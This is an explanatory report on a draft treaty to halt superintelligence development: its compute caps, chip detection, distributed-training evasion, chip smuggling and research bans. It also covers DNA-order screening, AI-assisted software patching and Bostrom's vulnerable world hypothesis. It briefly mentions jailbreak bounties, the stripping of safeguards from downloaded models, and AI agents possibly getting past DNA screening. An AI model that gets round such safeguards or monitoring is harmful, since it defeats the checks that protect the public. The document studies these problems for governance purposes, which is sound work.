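In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a complete draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. The institute is an American nonprofit that sees superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Under the treaty, the United States and China would form an Executive Council, and both would have to support its decisions. Other countries could join the agreement. A technical body would do the daily work, subject to a veto by either country.

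The draft limits training by the number of operations:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits its code and data in advance and uses only approved methods; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

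The ban would have covered well-known open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and gpt-oss-120b, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Any group of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely for permitted work, such as running existing models. Chips in different buildings would count as one cluster if they worked together. The technical body would also track new chips from the factory, and members would normally refuse to sell them to countries outside the agreement.

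Governments would have 120 days to register every cluster above the limit. That deadline looks unrealistic for the smallest ones, since registering them would take until the second year, according to the estimate in the draft's own appendix.

The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips and on training AI outside monitored sites. Funding, teaching or publishing this research would also be illegal. Work on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would remain legal.

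Members could request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's approval. Approval needs consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Each would therefore rely heavily on its own intelligence services. The agreement would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum abroad.

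Enforcement would start with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a project, including one in a country that had never joined. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its registered chips.

### What sixteen chips can do

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision the draft uses as its standard, but developers never get the full speed. At 40% of that speed, 16 chips perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so they would reach 10²² operations in about 18 days and 10²⁴ in about five years. Scher and colleagues assume faster, less precise arithmetic and 50% of its full speed, which shortens those times to about seven days and two years.

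Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A small team with that much money could pass the 10²² threshold within weeks on chips it never had to register. It would break the rules if it didn't report the run, but inspectors might never know. The team would need years to reach the 10²⁴ ban.

A small actor could also do a lot without breaking any of the draft's limits on compute. The startup's biology model in the example about national laws needed 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, which would take 16 chips about three days. Stripping the safeguards from a downloaded model usually takes far fewer than 10²² operations. The draft would do more about small actors indirectly, by stopping large developers from training and releasing stronger models for them to use.

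The limits would also weaken as training methods improved. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, as in the trend described earlier, then after two years 10²⁴ operations would achieve what took 3.6 × 10²⁵ at the start. The training caps and the cluster limit would both have to fall by a factor of six each year to keep the same capability out of reach.

Scher and colleagues assume a threefold improvement each year without research restrictions. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) assumes that the restrictions would slow this to 1.5-fold.

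| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10²⁴ FLOP is worth after two years | How often the caps must halve | Cluster limit needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | About every 20 months | 7 H100s |
| Threefold | 9 × 10²⁴ | About every 7½ months | Fewer than 2 H100s |
| Sixfold | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | About every 4½ months | Less than half an H100 |

The draft schedules a review conference every three years. At the sixfold annual rate, an unchanged cap would allow the equivalent of 216 times as much computing by the first conference. The head of the technical body could lower a cap immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. The two countries might have to agree on new cuts two or three times a year.

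The cluster limit would be harder to keep lowering. At the sixfold rate, it would fall below a single H100 in about a year and a half, and inspectors would soon have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and consider it morally undesirable anyway, which is one of their main reasons for wanting to restrict research.

The draft's numbers are already out of date. It sets the ban slightly below the compute used for leading models of 2025. After another year of threefold improvement, 10²⁴ operations would be enough to match DeepSeek-V3, or gpt-oss-120b if the improvement were sixfold. A government that adopted the text in December 2026 would need lower caps from the first day.

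### Finding the chips

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

| Tool | What it can reveal | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories and sales records | Who bought chips, and which ones are missing from the register | Resold and smuggled chips; less reliable for domestic searches at about 100 chips or fewer |
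| Site inspections | Whether chips are present, and how many | Inspectors must know where to look; less reliable at 16 chips; at most 20 challenge inspections per country a year |
| Satellite and aerial images | Large buildings, substations and waste heat | Less reliable at about 1,000 chips; little use at 100 |
| Electricity records | Sites that use far more power than their stated business needs | Little use at about 1,000 chips or fewer |
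| Interviews | Undeclared sites, through builders, technicians and researchers | Less reliable for the smallest clusters, which few people know about |
| Whistleblower protection | Secret projects of any size | One person working alone, or a group whose members stay loyal |

These tools work best together. For example, a satellite might spot an aluminium smelter with an unusual cooling system, and an inspector could then check whether it was really a data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment could help reveal hidden sites.

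For the smallest clusters, Scher and colleagues rely more on police work, such as undercover operations against illegal chip dealers. They also propose paying owners to hand over their chips. Neither method would find every cluster, but both would make keeping one riskier or less attractive.

After inspectors find a site, they still need to know whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one. During training, chips compute together and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. Answering users' questions doesn't produce such a regular pattern.

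*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a power meter, outside the operator's control, that is designed to detect this rhythm. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught at least 96% of training runs when the operator wasn't trying to hide them. Only one of eight ways to hide a run seriously weakened the method, and a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of those runs. In small-scale training, hiding a run this way took about two to four times as much compute to produce an equally good model.

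Nobody has tested this meter on a real data centre yet, and other work with a similar rhythm could trigger it. The meter also can't find a site that inspectors don't know about.

### Checking a ban on research

Research is harder to monitor than large training runs because many experiments are small. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) cites evidence that around half the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop. Scher considers clusters of this size effectively undetectable.

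A researcher with a promising idea usually needs more chips to test it at a larger scale, because many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Inspectors are more likely to know about a larger cluster, and they could check the code for unfamiliar methods before training began. This would make a secret discovery difficult to use on monitored chips. The safeguard fails if the researcher has access to a large secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

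Scher lists 28 possible measures. Whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would probably be the most useful for finding secret projects. An American programme for reporting financial crime gives informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could station auditors in known AI companies and use an AI system to search the companies' code for banned work. The system would show inspectors only what bears on compliance, but its developers would have to make sure that the companies couldn't trick it.

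Scher estimates that only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and guesses that a ban would cut work on it to 1–10% of its previous level. Isolated researchers would probably make slow progress unless they found an entirely new approach.

A secret project run by people has to recruit experts, any of whom might report it. If AI did most of the research, such a project would need little more than chips and a capable model. As AI takes on more of this work, detection methods that rely on reports from insiders may become less useful.

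### Training across many small sites

In standard training, thousands of chips constantly exchange results over very fast connections. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer and send each other much less data, so an ordinary internet connection may be enough.

Rahman estimates from a simulation that a developer could exceed the draft's 10²⁴ limit in two years with less than $2 million of hardware, spread across sites each too small to need registration. That is too expensive for most hobbyists, but not for a well-funded startup or criminal syndicate. The draft would forbid the arrangement because the sites work together, but inspectors would still have to discover that they do.

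Larger models cost far more to train this way because the method wastes more compute as the number of sites grows. Rahman puts the hardware cost at $31 million for 10²⁵ operations and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶. The biggest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about half the draft's limit, so the estimate for 10²⁶ is much more speculative than the one for 10²⁴.

Rahman expects whistleblower rewards and a chip registry with location checks to work well against non-state actors, but less well against governments. Monitoring internet traffic would achieve very little against either, because most traffic is encrypted and the volumes are unremarkable.

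Rahman also recommends the cluster memory limit that is now in the draft. The limit would raise the cost of a secret 10²⁵ model by about half and require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. Each extra site needs equipment and staff, which gives investigators more chances to find the project.

Some critics think the whole approach is mistaken. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Mueller's argument that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would take unrealistic control over computers in general. The paper accepts that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade if distributed methods keep improving. Rahman's figures support Mueller at the draft's low threshold, but they suggest that frontier-scale training would still need billions of dollars of hardware, which is difficult to buy unnoticed.

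The computing used to run models can also be spread out. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that many small deployments could together use as much compute as one large one without any of them crossing a threshold.

### Chips already sold or smuggled

A register of new chips would miss the ones people already own. Some older chips can't run location-tracking software, and owners of the others could refuse to install it. The draft therefore depends on finding existing chips through sales records, but these may not show where a chip is if it has been resold or smuggled.

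The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have continued to bring them in. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and one million H100s had probably reached China illegally by late 2025. Even 100,000 would be enough for 6,250 clusters of 16 chips.

Prosecutors in Taiwan have charged nine people over a network that allegedly smuggled 74 servers into China and tried to send another 56, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*. If each server held eight chips, a common design, the 74 servers would supply enough for 37 clusters of 16 chips. One defendant is an Nvidia manager, though Nvidia says it found no sign that the manager knew of the scheme.

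American authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that denies wrongdoing. They have charged 17 people in six other investigations, according to BusinessToday's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas* reports that prosecutors have demanded information from Nvidia as a witness.

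Chinese companies can rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of the capacity in Johor, a Malaysian data-centre hub, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). American rules issued in mid-November 2026 require overseas data centres that serve customers in China and certain other countries to identify who is using their chips. Nvidia has also said it will require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tool that checks where their chips are.

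These export controls are meant to keep chips away from China, but the draft agreement would need China's help to find them. Chinese police could search places that American investigators can't, but a register of smuggled chips would raise the same dispute over export controls as foreign inspectors would.

### Capability gained after training

A cap on new training does little about models that already exist. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, many of them available for download. Their limit of 10²³ operations on further training is meant to prevent large improvements to these models, but smaller changes could still matter. Users can also improve a model's performance by giving it tools or letting it work longer on each problem, neither of which counts as training.

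Under the draft, the technical body would test models trained under its supervision and could tighten the limits if the models had become too capable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if an existing model could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them.

In August 2025, they thought existing models probably couldn't do much to advance superintelligence, which made monitoring easier. Since then, AI has taken on more AI research, and open-weight models can now attack up-to-date browsers. A new version of the agreement would therefore need stronger controls on running models, which would be more intrusive and harder to apply to small clusters.

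### Objections to the agreement

Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They argue that it is necessary here because better algorithms would defeat any limit on chips, and that the ban could be narrow. Among the precedents they cite is a 1946 American law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovers it. But the courts have never settled whether that law violates freedom of speech. A ban on AI research would also affect far more people, since machine learning has many peaceful uses and the technical body could change which research is legal.

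The agreement would also concentrate power in two governments, which could veto the technical body's decisions, approve or block inspections, and monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that unrestricted development could be worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This is persuasive only to someone who thinks such a system is likely and that its makers could control it. Scher's later paper warns that governments could misuse some of the verification measures for political repression. The risk is small for whistleblower protection and much greater for software that monitors researchers' computers.

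The political obstacles are at least as serious as the technical ones. Scher and colleagues say that governments don't yet have the will to adopt their agreement, and Trump opposes global regulation. The draft would allow limits on chip production. In Gan's model, such limits would make a pause easier to maintain, but only if the United States and China both agreed.

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could start with smaller steps, such as exchanging information about large data centres and funding research on verification. Barnett and colleagues want international tracking of AI hardware to begin soon, because inspectors may later have to find any chip sold without a record.

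## Defences that do not depend on stopping every actor

Even under strict limits on chips, small clusters would keep running and people would still have downloaded models on their home computers. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, therefore argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments can delay the spread of a dangerous capability but can't prevent it indefinitely.

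Toner distinguishes the frontier, which keeps moving, from a fixed level of capability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. Only a few developers work at the frontier, but a fixed level of capability gets cheaper to reach every year, so a policy meant to contain it must cover more and more people. She imagines a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium. Eventually, inspectors would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

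Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the diffusion lag, the time between a dangerous capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During this time, defenders know what is coming and can prepare. Toner supports short delays, such as holding back open-weight releases, because they lengthen the buffer. She also wants better forecasts so that defenders can start preparing sooner.

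*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides such preparations by when they take effect. Avoidance makes a harmful act harder or riskier to attempt, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving access to its network. The company can hide staff addresses (avoidance), train people to spot such messages (defence), and plant false documents on its servers so that stolen files are less useful (remedy).

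### Whether the defence arrives in time

An adaptation buffer helps only if the defence is in place before the diffusion lag runs out. This requires N + P + D ≤ L, where N is the time defenders take to notice the capability, P the time to prepare a defence, D the time to deploy it, and L the diffusion lag.

Suppose a frontier model can break into a common piece of hospital software, and criminals will have an equally capable model in 12 months. The developer takes one month to notice this ability, the software's maker takes two to write and test a fix, and 1,000 hospitals install it at a steady rate over the next six. The last hospital installs the fix after nine months, three months before criminals have the equally capable model.

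If the lag is only four months, the short end of the British estimate for hacking, criminals get the model one month into the installation. About 833 hospitals are still exposed at that point, the last of them for another five months. The hospitals whose failure would do the most harm should therefore get the fix first.

Screening of DNA orders has moved much more slowly. President Trump ordered a new American policy in May 2025. The White House issued it on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and it takes full effect in October 2027, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit. That is about 29 months after the order, so a 12-month buffer that began with the order would have run out 17 months before the policy took full effect.

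Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short. A new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She also limits her argument to misuse, because societies have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of living with machines more capable than people.

### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who wants to engineer a virus almost always needs synthetic DNA. The materials for the poliovirus genome cost researchers $300,000 in 2002 and now cost less than $1,000, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), published by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Staff at Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds screening of DNA orders, wrote the paper, so they have a stake in this approach. They and their partners assessed more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to safety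 cabinets, and found none as promising as DNA synthesis. A DNA order shows both who the customer is and what the customer wants. Only about 200 companies make gene-length DNA, a third of them in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the European Union.

Companies that screen DNA orders compare each one with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms. If an order matches, the company looks into the customer, the institution and the purpose before deciding whether to make the DNA. Many large companies do this voluntarily. Gammack, who heads a DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a competitor can skip the checks and win the order. IFP says several undercover tests found the industry's screening inadequate against a determined buyer, although it knows of no case in which anyone used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

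Gammack worries that one careless company can undo everyone else's work, which would make screening a weakest-link good. IFP disagrees, arguing that a malicious buyer who can't tell which companies screen risks arrest with every order. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that lets police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had one.

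A calculation shows how much this argument depends on the police. Suppose an attacker chooses companies at random, screening catches 90% of dangerous orders, and the attacker tries again after each refusal unless the police intervene.

| Share of companies that screen | Attacker's chance of success if police never follow up | Chance if police stop the attacker after half of all refusals |
|---|---|---|
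| 20% | 100% | 90% |
| 50% | 100% | 71% |
| 80% | 100% | 44% |
| 100% | 100% | 18% |

If refusals have no consequences, a persistent attacker will eventually succeed. An attacker who knows which companies don't screen can go straight to one of them. In IFP's model, which allows for this, screening brings little benefit until 50–60% of companies do it. IFP wants at least 80% to screen by 2030 and opposes publishing lists of those that do. The new American policy may undermine that secrecy, because researchers have to know which suppliers the government has certified.

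Under the policy, anyone with federal funding for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must generally block any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised. Those systems will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

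A garage-scale actor has no federal funding to lose, and NTI points out that the policy doesn't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals. NTI adds that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026) relays further objections that experts raised with the journal *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy leaves out benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter DNA without ordering any. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warns that very short fragments fall below the threshold. The National Institute of Standards and Technology must write the standards and test the screening systems, but it has no guaranteed funding for the work.

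Short fragments have become a bigger problem since the summer. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) report in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that checking gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself because there are new ways to join fragments, and that AI agents may be able to get past many current screening procedures. They expect better software to help, but say they would put less effort into screening if it stopped being a robust defence.

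Two bills in Congress, including the Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, would extend screening beyond federally funded buyers. Both face the same early-January deadline as the frontier AI bills. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a letter in June asking for mandatory screening, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Most of the cost would fall on DNA companies rather than AI developers, but leading DNA companies also want a law.

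Other countries are at a similar stage. The EU's Biotech Act includes screening but was still a proposal in June 2026, according to Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap* (2026). Britain has only guidance, though The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reported in August that ministers were considering a law. New Zealand has introduced a bill. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread screening without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers. IFP knows of a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool for this reason.

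### Checking customers and monitoring use

AI and cloud companies can also vet customers before giving them access to sensitive services, for example by reading their publication records, confirming their employers and searching sanctions lists. IFP cites a study of DNA customers in which AI assistance cut the cost of screening each one from $14.04 to $1.18 without reducing accuracy. IFP also proposes a credential that researchers could earn once and then use with both DNA suppliers and AI companies. A virologist with the credential could get fuller answers from a model than the public does, but anyone who stole it would gain access to several services at once.

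American AI companies mostly decide for themselves how strict to be. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that the new DNA policy places duties on suppliers and buyers rather than AI developers. The November rules on identifying customers of overseas data centres are meant to enforce export controls, so they would not catch an American criminal who rents a few chips at home. Identity checks also fail when someone steals an account or resells access, as happened repeatedly in the cases Anthropic disclosed.

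Monitoring can catch some of these people because it is based on what customers do, not who they claim to be. Companies also pay outsiders to find weaknesses in their safeguards. OpenAI has offered up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets round ChatGPT's biology safeguards on many questions. But monitoring covers only hosted models, and Puri expects attackers to turn to small offline models as companies ban more accounts.

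Screening and monitoring both produce warnings that somebody has to follow up. If a DNA supplier refuses a buyer and an AI company bans the same buyer that week, the buyer may not look dangerous to either company alone. Monrad and colleagues think it is increasingly important to pass such signals to the police. Sentinel Bio is also starting to work on contract laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens.

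Police can already act against hacking, fraud and attempts to make biological weapons, which are crimes in most countries. But the American law on handling dangerous pathogens covers only listed organisms and toxins, and police may need months of help from abroad to reach a suspect in another country. Bernardi and colleagues count the threat of punishment as a form of avoidance. Such a threat does little to deter someone who is willing to die, so police would have to find that person before the attack.

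### Repairing software before attackers reach it

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, an attempt to use the adaptation buffer for software by giving defenders Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had anything comparable. The first partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. Anthropic also gave access to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

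The first flaws to be repaired included a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. But Anthropic said at the launch that more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unrepaired. Epoch AI later measured a rise in reported flaws, but that also counts discoveries, which don't protect users until they install a fix.

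Most hospitals, water companies, local governments and volunteer projects had no access of their own. Some benefited indirectly, since a hospital that runs Windows is safer when Microsoft fixes flaws in Windows. The project did much less for organisations with custom-built programs or equipment that its maker no longer supports.

On 27 August 2026, more than 100 organisations signed OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which asks for wider access. The signers, including Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, warned that defenders had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The letter followed the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's similar incidents, as The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* recounts.

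The letter asks every organisation to treat cyber defence almost as urgently as an attack already under way. For example, a hospital that can't update a machine without interrupting care should protect it in some other way. The signers want governments to pay for defence at essential services that lack money or staff, and AI companies to provide models, funding and hands-on help. They also want security companies to judge progress by how many organisations they protect and how quickly they contain attacks.

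TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* points out that the letter is voluntary, sets no deadlines or funding amounts, and doesn't specify which signers will provide the help. Some signers used it to promote products they already sold. A water company with one part-time technician would need a named supplier and a budget to benefit from the letter.

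The law does little to speed up the installation of security updates. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties are due to start in December 2027, requires makers of connected products to supply these updates but doesn't make most owners install them. In the United States, federal agencies have deadlines for fixing flaws that attackers are already using, but most private organisations have no such general duty.

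### If one person could devastate civilisation

All these defences let some attackers through. Societies can survive that when the attack is fraud or most kinds of hacking, but Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" considers a technology that would be ruinous if even one attacker succeeded. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no known way to put one back. So far the balls have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

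His argument for extreme measures, as it applies to small actors, has four premises:

- If technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make mass destruction easy enough for an individual or small group.
- Governments can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing what the law forbids.
- The world has no dependable way to make every country cooperate, even against a grave common danger.
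- Human motives vary so much that somebody would use the technology, whatever the cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls weak policing, weak global governance and this variety of motives the "semi-anarchic default condition". He argues that if the urn contains a black ball, devastation is extremely likely unless the world leaves that condition. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population. He thinks that halting all technological progress is unrealistic, and that changing people's motives would not work unless it reached almost everyone. That leaves policing that can intercept nearly any individual, and global governance strong enough that no country becomes a refuge. As an illustration, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, which AI would monitor and officers would check.

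Such a system is very error-prone when attackers are rare. Suppose a government watches 100 million people, of whom 100 are planning mass murder. Each year the system flags 99% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 99 planners and about 100,000 innocent people, so only one flagged person in 1,000 is a planner. It also has a 63% chance of missing at least one planner (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and one is enough to cause a catastrophe in Bostrom's scenario. If officers act only when a second, independent check of the same accuracy agrees, the number of innocent people flagged falls to about 100, but the chance of missing at least one planner rises to 87%.

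Narrower monitoring produces a smaller share of false alarms. If 1,000 customers a year order dangerous DNA sequences and one of them is planning an attack, a system with the same accuracy gives about one false alarm for every correct one. It also avoids monitoring people who don't order these sequences.

A government could also turn general surveillance against journalists or political opponents, and if a world government did so, no free country would remain to resist it. Enforcement would also be difficult. The Knight First Amendment Institute paper *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that controlling nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those controls were at least somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, whereas anyone can copy a model.

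Another objection is that Bostrom gives too little weight to defensive technology. How many people a new virus kills depends partly on how soon doctors detect it, whether hospitals have enough protective equipment, and how quickly companies can make a vaccine. Better preparation could therefore let civilisation survive a technology that would otherwise have devastated it. In October 2026, Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to strengthen its resilience to biological threats, with up to £300 million from the government and companies, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

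Such defences take time to reach people. IFP notes that the COVID-19 vaccination campaign was the fastest in history, yet low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. Some future weapon might also have no practical defence, and the case for Bostrom's remedy is strongest in that case. He also recommends developing protective technology faster and dangerous technology more slowly.

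Bostrom says the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger policing and global governance, in proportion to how likely it is to be true. He doesn't claim that it is true, and he says other considerations could outweigh that reason. He accepts that surveillance could help despots stay in power and that a world government could itself cause a lasting catastrophe. He also considers whether governments could build such a system in advance and switch it on only if a black ball appeared, but warns that building it would be dangerous even if nobody intended to use it.
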